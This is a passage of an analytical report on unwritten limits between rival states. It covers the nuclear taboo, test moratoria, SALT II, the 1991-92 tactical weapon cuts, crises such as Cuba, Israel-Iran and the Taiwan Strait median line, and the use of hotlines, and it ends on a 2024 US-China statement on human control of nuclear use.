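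Another position lies between the taboo and pure self-interest. Tannenwald acknowledges that theorists who assume rational states could accept the taboo as a useful convention, since nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive and there is no defence against them. This is close to Schelling's view of "no nuclear weapons" as the one line that everybody can see. A state that keeps to the line for this reason is protecting a tacit understanding, because it expects that if it used even one small bomb, others would feel free to do the same, whereas a true taboo would restrain it even if nobody could ever follow its example.

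### What the public would accept

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested the taboo on the American public. Respondents read a news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear weapon. The United States could attack it with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The stated odds of success varied between respondents. When both attacks had a 90 per cent chance of working, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear one. That share rose to 39 per cent when the conventional attack had a 70 per cent chance, and to 51 per cent when it had a 45 per cent chance. The paper concluded that public aversion to using nuclear weapons was weak and depended mostly on their military usefulness.

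In 2015, Sagan and Valentino surveyed Americans about a choice like Truman's at the end of the Second World War. In a hypothetical war with Iran, the United States could either invade, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56 per cent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 per cent when it would kill two million. When conventional bombing would kill 100,000, 67 per cent preferred it to invading. That is about 11 points more than for the nuclear bomb with the same death toll, which suggests that Americans object to nuclear weapons as such, though not very strongly.

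In survey experiments that varied which country carried out a nuclear attack, Schwartz (2024) found that people in the United States and India were no less likely to support an attack by an ally or partner than one by their own government. Support ranged from 37 to 54 per cent, he wrote in Lawfare. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so retaliation in kind was not a concern. The experiments tested an idea found in the American policy paper NSC 68, which predicted in 1950 that the public would probably support its own government's use of the bomb, while proportionately more people abroad would condemn it.

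These results count against the claim that voters would regard nuclear use as unthinkable. They are weaker evidence of why leaders have held back, because respondents face no consequences for their answers and nobody has asked the same questions of presidents fighting a real war. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in the journal International Organization, criticises this research for theoretical problems that make it harder to understand past and future non-use. If governments avoid the bomb only because it kills too many civilians, new warheads that are small and accurate could weaken their restraint, but accuracy would make no difference if governments believe that any nuclear explosion would set a precedent.

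Press and his colleagues found some evidence that people worry about setting a precedent. Americans who opposed a nuclear strike seemed to do so mainly because they feared that other states would later use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Even people who have no moral objection to the bomb could have that reason to keep a tacit understanding.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

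Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear devices in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Radioactive fallout alarmed people around the world. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. It gave up little, since it had just finished a series of tests and knew the Americans were about to begin one. In August, Cumming advised the Secretary of State that Moscow seemed to be exploiting a normal pause for political purposes (*Memorandum From Cumming (INR) to John Foster Dulles*).

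That summer scientists from both sides met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests. They thought a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions of at least one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions of at least five kilotons. Encouraged by their conclusions, Eisenhower offered on 22 August to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations on a permanent ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958).

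All three powers hurried to test before the negotiations opened on 31 October, and the United States fired 13 devices in the last week. The Soviet Union had agreed to the date for talks but not to a moratorium, and it tested twice more in early November. On 7 November Eisenhower (1958) declared in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that these tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would continue its suspension "for the time being". The Soviet Union then stopped testing. If the United States had followed a strict tit-for-tat strategy, it would have resumed testing at once, and there might have been no moratorium.

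Nobody built the control posts, and each side relied on its own instruments and spies. The United States had stopped testing "primarily on good faith", according to Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop*. In August 1959 Eisenhower extended the suspension by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. Two days later, Moscow promised not to test unless the Western powers did, according to *Atom Tests* in the New Zealand newspaper The Press (1959).

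Eisenhower let the American promise not to test lapse at the end of 1959. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he said the United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but would announce any decision to do so in advance. Although only this promise of notice remained, neither side tested for another twenty months. France, which was not part of the arrangement, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Because France was a Western power, Moscow could argue that the conditions it had set for its own restraint were no longer met.

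The moratorium on nuclear tests left unclear whether very small nuclear releases counted as tests. In 1959 scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, realised that an accident might set off some of the weapons that had entered service the year before. They could not check this by calculation, and the moratorium ruled out a normal test. According to *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), the laboratory instead detonated the ordinary explosives in a bomb that contained too little uranium or plutonium for a real nuclear explosion, then gradually increased the amount from one experiment to the next. Eisenhower approved, and Washington told the laboratory that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test". Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments underground, and the largest released as much nuclear energy as four-tenths of a pound of explosive.

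The US government kept the experiments secret but had an announcement ready in case they became known. The experiments made existing bombs safer and probably did little to help anyone design new ones. Still, the United States had decided for itself what its promise allowed, and the Soviet Union could neither see the experiments nor object to them.

American officials had the same problem with Soviet conduct. In July 1961 a panel of scientists under Wolfgang Panofsky told President Kennedy that they did not know whether the Soviet Union had tested in secret, since it could have done so underground without leaving any evidence. According to the panel's summary, in the Office of the Historian's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* (1961), three to four years of extensive secret testing could give Moscow superior nuclear weapons if the United States continued to hold back. The panel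 saw no urgent military need to test and thought a reasonable delay would do no serious harm. In *Letter From the Director of Defense Research and Engineering*, however, Brown (1961) thought the same lack of evidence made it "prudent to assume" that the Soviets might have been cheating. He also passed on the Pentagon's view that underground tests should resume as soon as politics allowed.

The Soviet Union broke the moratorium openly, announcing on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing and doing so two days later. The White House (1961) called the announcement "atomic blackmail". *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), which American intelligence agencies produced a week after the first test, explained that Soviet commanders wanted tests, especially for defences against missiles. Moscow had apparently hoped that the United States would resume first and take the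 blame. When it did not, the crisis over West Berlin supplied a political motive. The agencies thought that the Soviet leaders had probably decided in late July, after months of preparing the test sites, and that they wanted to frighten the West into concessions.

Kennedy and the British Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, offered on 3 September to give up atmospheric tests without waiting for a wider agreement. The Soviet Union went on testing, and on 5 September Kennedy (1961), in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, ordered the United States to resume testing underground. Its first underground test came on 15 September, but it did not test in the atmosphere again until the following spring. By early November the Soviet Union had exploded some 45 devices, including the largest bomb ever tested. Everyone saw the breach at once, but the Soviet Union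 still gained from it, because it had prepared and could test heavily before the United States was ready.

A later moratorium has lasted much longer. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. Even so, there have been fewer than 12 tests in three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Since 1961, a worldwide network of sensors has made secret tests much riskier, and computer simulation has let the established nuclear powers maintain their weapons without explosions.

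Even so, the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Trump accused Russia and China of having already tested, which they deny. In September 2026, Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* described the voluntary moratorium as in doubt.

### SALT II without ratification

Unlike the moratorium, SALT II set out its limits in a negotiated text with specific numbers, though it was never ratified. It capped each side's long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers at 2,400, falling to 2,250, and set a smaller cap of 1,320 on missiles with several warheads and bombers with cruise missiles. It also allowed each side only one new type of light intercontinental missile.

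The American signal was less precise than the treaty. In May 1982, more than a year after the "not undercut" statement, President Reagan told a press conference that SALT II "simply legitimizes an arms race". As Lipson notes in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Reagan added that the parts both sides were observing concerned monitoring each other's weapons. He endorsed the promise later that month, but it was still unclear which provisions the United States would follow.

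Each side checked the other with satellites and radar, which could count missile silos, submarines and bombers fairly well. The serious disputes were about what was inside the missiles. The Soviet Union declared the SS-24 as its one permitted new type and described the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13, which the treaty allowed if the changes were small. The United States maintained that the SS-25 was a second new type. It also complained that Soviet engineers were encoding the radio signals from missile tests, which made such questions harder to settle. The treaty banned encoding only when it impeded verification, so the two sides could also disagree about whether the encoding was allowed.

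In a confidential report to Congress in 1984, Reagan accused Moscow of breaking "political commitments" as well as legal obligations. Moscow denied the charges and made its own. In June 1985 Reagan renewed the American promise to stay within the limits, but said that the Soviet Union could not undo its work on the SS-25 and that the United States reserved the right to a proportionate response. To keep the promise, he chose to dismantle an older but still usable missile submarine when a new one was ready.

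The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. On 27 May 1986 the White House announced that future decisions about American forces would depend on the Soviet threat, not the SALT limits. The United States exceeded those limits on 28 November, when the Air Force brought its 131st cruise-missile B-52 into service. The American promise had lasted a little over five years, and American forces stayed within the limits for about six months after it ended.

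The disputes with the Soviet Union were probably a real reason for the American exit, but not the only one. Reagan had opposed the treaty before he took office, and some of his officials had wanted to abandon it from the start. Each new bomber and submarine also made it harder to comply. After the exit, Moscow said it would keep to the limits for the time being, and a year later the two governments signed a treaty on medium-range missiles. Neither side rushed to build far beyond the old ceilings, which suggests that SALT II was not restraining them much by then.

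### The matched cuts of 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after hardliners failed to overthrow Gorbachev, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would give up most of its tactical nuclear weapons. These are meant for use on battlefields and at sea, unlike the long-range weapons that SALT covered. The Soviet Union had thousands of its own spread across republics that were about to become independent. Bush wanted Moscow to bring them under control before the country broke up, and a treaty would have taken too long.

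Bush promised to destroy all American nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, a little over 2,000 weapons. He also promised to remove about 500 tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and naval air bases. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. The offer resembled Garwin's 1985 scheme, except that Bush said from the start that his cuts were permanent.

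Gorbachev answered on 5 October. He promised to destroy all Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and to remove tactical weapons from ships and submarines. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, repeated these promises and added that Russia would destroy a third of its sea-based tactical warheads, half of its warheads for anti-aircraft missiles and half of its air-launched tactical weapons.

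By May 1992 all the tactical nuclear weapons from the other former Soviet republics were in Russia, and in July Bush announced that the United States had finished its withdrawals. The size of the Russian cuts is much less certain. Estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 warheads to nearly 22,000, and one Russian estimate was that Moscow had promised to destroy 13,700. In 2005 Russia claimed to have reduced its stockpile by three-quarters. The American government later estimated that between 1,000 and 2,000 warheads remained. If these figures are even roughly right, the two sides removed far more warheads without a treaty than most treaties have removed.

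The promises did not provide for inspection, so nobody outside Russia has confirmed its figures. American officials said in 2004 that Russia did not seem to have carried out all its commitments, particularly on weapons for its ground forces. Russian officials replied that the promises had been goodwill gestures, not obligations. Since then Russia has deployed Iskander short-range missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads, and in 2023 it announced that it was stationing tactical weapons in Belarus. The U.S. Congress has funded a new nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines, a plan that is hard to reconcile with Bush's promise.

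The original cuts may also have depended little on reciprocity. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved that July, and American artillery shells that could reach only as far as the former East Germany had lost their purpose. Bush might well have scrapped them whatever Gorbachev did. Doubts about Russia's restraint have grown as its conventional forces have weakened relative to NATO's, because that weakness has made tactical weapons more valuable to it.

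### Comparing the four limits

| Limit | Clarity of the line | Visibility of a breach | Cost of restraint | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-use in war | Very clear | Immediate | Usually low | 81 years so far |
| Test moratorium | Clear except for tiny explosions | Good in the atmosphere, poor underground | High and rising | 2 years 10 months |
| SALT II | Clear on numbers, disputed on new missiles | Good for launchers, poor for missile design | Rising | 5 to 6 years |
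| Cuts of 1991–92 | Clear for whole types, less so for fractions | Poor | Low at first, later higher for Russia | 35 years so far, in part |

Non-use has lasted longest, and it has the clearest line and the breach that would be easiest to see. But the test moratorium also had a clear line and quick detection, and the Soviet Union ended it openly. The cuts of 1991 and 1992 lasted even though breaches were hard to see. That may even have helped them last, since the United States could never prove a Russian breach serious enough to justify bringing its own weapons back. Uncertainty can lead a state to abandon a limit or to keep it. Brown wanted to resume testing because the Soviets might have been cheating, whereas later American governments suspected Russia for years and mostly left things as they were.

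How much states gave up by observing each limit fits the four outcomes better. Limits lasted when the weapons they ruled out were of little use, and broke when generals and laboratory scientists wanted what was ruled out. But nobody measured beforehand how much states were giving up. That makes it easy to infer the sacrifice from the outcome, by assuming that restraint had come to require a large one because a government abandoned it, or that a weapon was useless because nobody used it.

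These four cases cannot show how often unwritten limits succeed. They are well known because they lasted unusually long, removed an unusually large number of weapons or ended in a public quarrel. Limits that failed within weeks, or that one side proposed and the other never noticed, have left few records. The cases are also not independent, since the same two powers dominated all four and learned from one to the next. Calculating a success rate would require a list of every time rivals tried to establish such a limit, and nobody has compiled one.

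## Why do unwritten limits break in a crisis?

Rivals can leave the details of an unwritten limit vague until a crisis, when each government has to decide within days whether the other has broken it and how to respond. It may then discover that the two sides never had quite the same limit in mind.

### How limits fail

A state can break a limit in secret and reveal the result when it is too late to prevent. The Soviet Union did something like this in 1961, when it prepared a long series of nuclear tests while still observing the moratorium. The rival must then accept the result or start a fight to reverse it, and most governments are much more willing to threaten a fight than to start one.

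A state can also act openly, in steps so small that none of them seems worth a fight. Strategists call this salami tactics. By the time the total matters, the rival has let so many steps pass that fighting over the next one would look arbitrary.

Sometimes an unwritten limit breaks even though neither side means to cheat. The two sides may remember the limit differently, as Western and Russian leaders did with the 1990 assurances on NATO. A shift in power or technology may make an old limit too great a burden for one side, as new weapons did for the United States under SALT II. Allies or voters may push a government into doing something its rival regards as a breach, or into punishing a breach it would rather overlook. And if a limit depends on both sides pretending not to notice violations, as it did when Soviet pilots fought Americans over Korea, it may not survive a violation that everyone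 can see.

### Why small steps are hard to stop

Small steps are especially hard to stop when the rival cannot tell exactly how large they are. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, models this problem. Two states have something worth 1 to divide, which is everything they save by not fighting. One of them, the claimant, takes a share x. The other sees only a blurred signal of x. If it accepts, it keeps 1 − x, and if it fights, both get nothing. It fights whenever the signal is above a threshold s*, so the claimant chooses x to maximise

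x × F(s*|x)

where F(s*|x) is the probability that the signal stays below the threshold.

In the model's most peaceful equilibrium, the claimant takes the whole amount. The other state then does equally well by accepting or fighting, but if it always accepted, the claimant would take even more and leave it worse off than if it had fought. So it has to fight often enough to make larger claims unprofitable, even though each state knows exactly what the other wants. If the errors in the signal follow a bell curve, Wolitzky's formula implies that the two states fight about 5 per cent of the time when the typical error is a tenth of the amount at stake, and about 30 per cent when it is half.

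If the states meet repeatedly and both can see the signal, a line can deter the claimant from taking everything. The other state accepts any signal below the line and fights over any signal above it. It has to fight, because letting one crossing pass would show both sides that deterrence has broken down. If only the other state sees the signal, nobody else can tell when it has failed to respond, so it has no reason to carry out a threat that would also hurt itself. Wolitzky finds that a wide range of strategies then cannot deter the claimant. In a version where a fight can never be called off, the chance that the two end up fighting approaches certainty over time.

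### The Cuban missile crisis

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union was sending arms and troops to Cuba, and President Kennedy tried to make clear the point at which he would object. In a statement on 4 September, he confirmed that Cuba had received anti-aircraft missiles with a range of 25 miles and warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if weapons that could threaten the United States appeared (White House, *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962*, 1962). Nine days later he told reporters that if the build-up became offensive, the country would do "whatever must be done" to protect itself, according to University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*.

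Moscow seemed to accept the distinction. On 11 September it stated publicly that its arms for Cuba were "designed exclusively for defensive purposes". Kennedy quoted those words in his televised speech of 22 October, reproduced by Claremont McKenna College. Still indignant three days later, he insisted in *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 25, 1962* (Kennedy, 1962) that he had "indicated very plainly" how he would regard offensive weapons, and had received "the most explicit assurances" that none were on their way.

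The warning was plain, but it came too late. Khrushchev had decided in May to send nuclear missiles, and the first of them landed in Cuba in September. American officials were also relying on a limit that nobody had stated. On 19 September their intelligence agencies judged that Moscow was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba, partly because it had never based such weapons outside its own territory. (It had in fact stationed a few in East Germany in 1959 and withdrawn them within months.)

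Kennedy had set a limit that he did not expect to have to defend. When he learned of the missiles in Cuba on 16 October, he told his advisers that he should have said the month before that he did not care. But he had said the opposite, and he thought that doing nothing would now increase the risks. Schelling had argued two years earlier that a state's response to a breach depends heavily on what it will appear to have accepted if it does not respond.

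Khrushchev had a different limit in mind, and he thought the United States had already broken it. By the spring of 1962, fifteen American Jupiter missiles were operational in Turkey, within range of Moscow. He wanted Americans to learn how it felt to have enemy missiles pointing at them. The two governments also meant different things by "defensive". American officials classified a weapon by what it could hit, while Soviet officials classified it by its purpose, which in this case was to protect Cuba from another invasion like the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Kennedy had half forgotten the Jupiters. When he told his advisers that the Soviet deployment was as if the United States had suddenly begun putting missiles in Turkey, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, reminded him that the United States had done so.

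Misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the crisis, though. The United States had installed its missiles openly, under an agreement with its NATO allies. The Cuban government urged Khrushchev to announce his deployment too, but he refused. He planned to reveal the missiles in November, when they would be ready to fire and the American congressional elections would be over. His secrecy is good evidence that he knew how Washington would react.

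An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, while Soviet troops were still building them, so Kennedy had time to consider responses short of an attack. On 18 October the Soviet foreign minister, Gromyko, visited him and described the aid to Cuba as defensive. Kennedy read out his September warning without revealing what he knew, according to the JFK Library. He could not have kept quiet much longer, because reporters were close to the story and Republicans had been accusing him for weeks of ignoring missiles in Cuba. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade.

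### How the two sides repaired the breach

On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that it also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. That evening Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told Ambassador Dobrynin that the Jupiters would be gone within four or five months but that Washington could not say so publicly. Khrushchev announced his withdrawal on 28 October. When Dobrynin brought a letter recording the promise about Turkey, Robert Kennedy handed it back. Only a handful of American officials knew of the promise, and they did not tell the NATO allies. The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, admitted in 1989 that he had edited the bargain out of Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir.

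The promise about Turkey was an informal agreement, but the promise not to invade Cuba came closer to a tacit understanding. Kennedy had made it conditional on United Nations inspections, which Fidel Castro refused to allow, so it never formally took effect, but both powers behaved as if it had. Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of their ships so that American aircraft could count them. In August 1970 a Soviet diplomat asked whether the understanding still held, and Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, confirmed that it did. A few weeks later American aircraft photographed what looked like a Soviet submarine base under construction at Cienfuegos, Cuba. The United States objected, mostly in private, and the work stopped.

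The repaired limit was easier to keep than the one it replaced, because each side now knew what the other would not accept, and an invasion or a missile base would be hard to hide.

American politics strained the understanding more than Soviet cheating did. In August 1979 Senator Frank Church, facing a difficult re-election, announced that there was a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. The Carter administration called the situation unacceptable. Moscow replied that the unit had been there since 1962, which was broadly true, and Washington had to accept its presence after all. The quarrel further damaged SALT II's prospects in the Senate.

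### Israel and Iran: an end to deniability

For many years Israel and Iran fought each other in ways that both could deny. Iran armed groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon and attacked through them. Israel bombed Iranian arms shipments in Syria and seldom admitted it. Israeli leaders called this the "campaign between the wars". CSIS's *The Wars After the War* cites two examples, attacks in 2013 on anti-aircraft missiles bound for Hezbollah and cyberattacks in 2021 on Iranian nuclear facilities. After assassins killed several Iranian scientists, Iran and Hezbollah retaliated in 2012 by bombing a bus carrying Israeli tourists in Bulgaria.

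The unwritten limit was that neither state's own forces would openly attack the other's territory. This still allowed a great deal of violence, and each side could choose how much of it to acknowledge. The limit was also lopsided. The Washington Institute argues that for decades the United States and Israel let Tehran set the rules for how they responded to attacks by its proxies. But Iran also tolerated sabotage and killings inside its borders.

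On 1 April 2024 an air strike destroyed a consular building beside the Iranian embassy in Damascus and killed seven officers of the Revolutionary Guards, including a senior general. As usual, Israel did not claim the strike. It had killed Iranian officers in Syria before, and its leaders seem to have expected a modest reply. But diplomatic premises have special protection under international law, and Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, said an attack on the consulate was like an attack on Iranian soil. The damage was also public, so he could not easily pretend that nothing important had happened.

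On the night of 13 April Iran fired about 300 drones and missiles at Israel, its first direct attack from its own territory. It had warned neighbouring states, and it declared the matter closed before the attack was over. Israel and its partners intercepted nearly everything. Six days later Israel hit an air-defence radar near Isfahan and said nothing, and Iranian officials played down the attack. For a few months it looked as though the two governments might restore the old pretence.

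The unwritten limits between Israel and Iran did not hold. In July 2024 a bomb in Tehran killed Ismail Haniyeh, the political leader of Hamas, and in September Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah. Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October, and Israel openly bombed Iran later that month. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and commanders on a much larger scale. *From proxy war to open conflict* (Shafaq News, 2025) reported that Iran answered within hours with hundreds of missiles and drones. On 22 June the United States joined Israel and bombed three nuclear facilities. The researcher Salah treats this as the climax of the break with decades of indirect fighting. On 28 February 2026 a joint American and Israeli operation killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

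One explanation is that restraint undermined Iran's threats. Asadian's *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence* begins with January 2020, when Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq after the United States killed General Qassem Soleimani. Advance warning helped prevent American deaths and allowed both sides to stop. But each measured reply also suggested to Iran's enemies that they could absorb its retaliation. This counts against the theory of reciprocity, in which a limited reply is supposed to preserve the limit.

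The balance of power was also shifting against Iran. Israel badly weakened Hezbollah in 2024, and the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria that December cut Iran's main route to Lebanon. The timing suggests that this shift mattered more than Iran's earlier caution. Israel had seen Iran respond with restraint for years, but it began a full-scale air war only after Iran had lost most of its ability to retaliate through allies.

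Some restraint survived into 2026, but it no longer ruled out open attacks. In June 2026 Israel and Iran exchanged fire for the first time since an April ceasefire, then appeared to back away within hours, each warning that it was ready to strike again, according to AP (2026). Iran also kept using deniable methods abroad, including criminal gangs and invented groups that claim responsibility for attacks, according to *Iran's Sleeper Networks, False Flags and the ISIS-K Question* from JISS, an Israeli think tank.

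By November, the United States and Iran were behaving similarly. President Trump described a new American attack on an Iranian air-defence system as "minor", according to The Times of Israel's *Trump says US launched 'minor' strikes on Iran*. Days later, Iran claimed to have struck an American radar in Bahrain, its first such claim since early September. The Times of Israel's *Trump says he'd consider it a defeat* (2026) called the situation a "fragile lull". Only a rough limit remains on how hard and how long to strike, with no obvious point at which an exchange becomes too large.

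### The median line in the Taiwan Strait

In the mid-1950s, just after the United States signed a defence treaty with Taiwan, an American general drew a median line down the strait between Taiwan and mainland China. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *The PLA Air Force Erases the Taiwan Strait Centerline*, the line was meant partly to stop Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, from drawing the United States into a war. Beijing never recognised the line and had no legal duty to respect it, but Chinese military aircraft did not cross it until 1999. Lawfare counted only four reported Chinese incursions between 1954 and 2020. The first came after Taiwan's president described relations with China as "state-to-state", and another happened when Chinese fighters tried to intercept an American spy plane.

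The Global Taiwan Institute attributes this long restraint mainly to Taiwan's air superiority, which it maintained with American support. For decades China had little to gain from crossing the line and lacked the means to do it often. If so, the line reflected where Chinese pilots could safely fly more than it reflected a mutual limit, and it was bound to weaken as China's air force improved.

In September 2020 Chinese aircraft crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait while Keith Krach, an American under-secretary of state, was visiting Taiwan. When a reporter asked about the line on 21 September, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin replied that "the so-called 'median line' is non-existent" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on September 21, 2020*, 2020). He also accused Washington of violating its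 own commitments on Taiwan by sending senior officials there, so in Beijing's account the United States had broken an understanding first.

Most Chinese flights stayed on the Chinese side of the line, but responding to them was already expensive for Taiwan. By October 2020 it had spent more than NT$30 billion, or 8.7 per cent of its defence budget, on intercepting and monitoring them, according to FPRI's *Breaking the Barrier* (2024). In March 2021 Taiwan stopped sending fighters to meet every aircraft and began tracking some from the ground instead. This was a sensible way to spare pilots and airframes, but it also let China make some flights without meeting Taiwanese fighters.

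China stopped observing the line in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan and China responded with large military exercises. Chinese aircraft crossed the line on three days in the almost two years before her visit and on 321 days in the two years after it, according to the news site Domino Theory. The table combines counts from Lewis (2023), *2022 in ADIZ Violations*, and Connell (2026), *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update*. Both use figures from Taiwan's defence ministry.

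| Period | Chinese aircraft crossing the line |
|---|---|
| All known crossings before August 2022 | Fewer than 24 |
| August 2022 | 302 |
| September to December 2022 | 261 |
| October 2024 | 366 |
| October 2025 | 222 |
| October 2026 | 137 |

China did fly fewer sorties around Taiwan in every month from January to October 2026 than in the same month of 2025. But there were still more crossings in an average week of October 2026 than in all the years before August 2022 combined, and larger surges remain possible. Focus Taiwan reported that 90 aircraft crossed in 24 hours during exercises in December 2025. China has also shifted some of its pressure to the sea. In October 2026 Taiwan detected more Chinese coastguard and other official ships than in any earlier month of the year.

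Wolitzky's model helps to explain why the median line failed. Both sides could see every crossing on radar, but nobody wanted to fight over one. In August 2022, Lee and Torode's *China moves to erase Taiwan Strait line* reported that American officials had told Reuters the crossings had little tactical importance and Washington saw little need to uphold the line. Taiwan's government said it would neither provoke nor escalate. Reuters' *Taiwan Strait crossings have 'destroyed' tacit agreement on median line* later reported that Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, had said Beijing had destroyed a tacit agreement and Taiwan would react if China crossed its "red line", but he did not say where that was. Each unanswered flight made the next more routine. The Strategist's *Beijing ditches median line as tensions rise in the Taiwan Strait* suggested that China might be trying to push the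 tacit boundary gradually towards Taiwan.

### Why keep a bad rule?

Schelling advised governments to be cautious about dropping an unwritten limit they dislike in the hope of finding a better one. He compared limits in war to unwritten law, whose authority comes from each side's belief that the other accepts it. If a state breaks such a rule, the rivals may end up with a limit that suits both of them less, or with none. The breach may also weaken other rules by showing that neither side can take them for granted.

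A replacement has to be as obvious to both sides as the old rule was, and they may have very little time to find one. Writing about surprise attack, Schelling imagined two nuclear powers that had each mistaken the other's precautions for an assault. To pull back safely, they would have to agree on how to stand down and prove they were complying, and he thought they would have a few hours at most. When time is that short, the only rule they can use may be one they both already know, even if it is a poor one.

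Events in the Taiwan Strait partly support him. After the median line, the next obvious line is the edge of Taiwan's territorial waters, 12 nautical miles from its coast. A Taiwanese official told Lee and Torode that Taiwan would have to respond if Chinese forces entered those waters. When Lewis wrote in 2023, nobody had publicly tracked a Chinese military aircraft in the airspace above them. The two sides seem to have found a new limit without negotiating, but it gives Taiwan less warning of an attack than the median line, which is about 40 kilometres from Taiwan's waters even at the narrowest part of the strait.

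Beijing, however, had little reason to regret the change. Schelling's argument applies only to a state that fears what would replace the rule. China expected to do better without the median line, and by 2025 Israel evidently thought it could do better without the ban on open attacks. The side that has grown stronger since a bad rule took hold is the most likely to break it.

### Do hotlines help?

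During the Cuban missile crisis, the US government took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev, and he announced over the radio that he was withdrawing the missiles partly to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link. Other rivals have since opened direct lines, with very uneven results.

| Crisis | Attempt to communicate | What happened |
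|---|---|---|
| Arab–Israeli war, 1967 | Moscow used the new link on the first day | Washington answered, and the two sides exchanged about 20 messages |
| Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, 1979 | Carter protested to Brezhnev | Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help |
| Collision of American and Chinese aircraft, 2001 | The American ambassador telephoned Chinese officials | Nobody answered for hours |
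| Attack on American-backed forces in Syria, 2018 | American officers called their Russian counterparts | The Russians denied that the attackers were theirs |
| Chinese balloon over the United States, 2023 | The US defence secretary asked to speak to his counterpart | Beijing refused |
| India–Pakistan fighting, 2025 | Pakistan's director of military operations called India's | They agreed to stop firing that afternoon |

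In 1967, the hotline between Washington and Moscow helped most when it removed a specific doubt. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson told Moscow that the aircraft he was sending towards the fighting were only going to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was entering the war.

Hotlines have helped much less when the caller's intentions were not in doubt, or when one side preferred silence. Beijing stopped answering a line to Taiwan in 2016, a few months after it opened, because it objected to Taiwan's new president. North Korea stopped taking the South's daily calls in April 2023. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Washington had tried its hotline to Beijing, it had rung for hours in an empty room. Chinese officials may lack authority to speak before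 their leaders have decided on a position. They have argued that safety measures encourage American forces to come closer, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed.

Hotlines were only one reason the crises that ended well did so. Other governments had pressed India and Pakistan hard to stop fighting, and Indian and Pakistani officers could settle the timing quickly because both sides were ready to stop. In Syria the hotline worked, but it did not prevent the fighting because Moscow would not admit that Russian mercenaries were taking part, and American aircraft then killed many of them. Deniability can keep a conflict limited, but it also leaves officials with little they can honestly say to each other.

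Schelling wanted rivals to be ready to verify each other's actions in a crisis, as well as to talk. In normal times, inspectors look for signs of cheating and are reassured if they find none. In a crisis, a government needs positive proof of what its rival is doing, and the rival may be desperate to provide it. He therefore recommended giving any inspection system more people and equipment than its everyday work required. For example, inspectors stationed in each country to monitor a nuclear test ban could also confirm during an alert that bombers had returned to base.

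## What limits on AI have rival states accepted without a treaty?

On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their governments had never said this together before. The leaders signed nothing, but each government included the point in its own published summary of the meeting. This was an informal agreement rather than a tacit understanding, because the leaders had stated the limit to each other. Neither government explained what human control required.

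### Who decides to use nuclear weapons?

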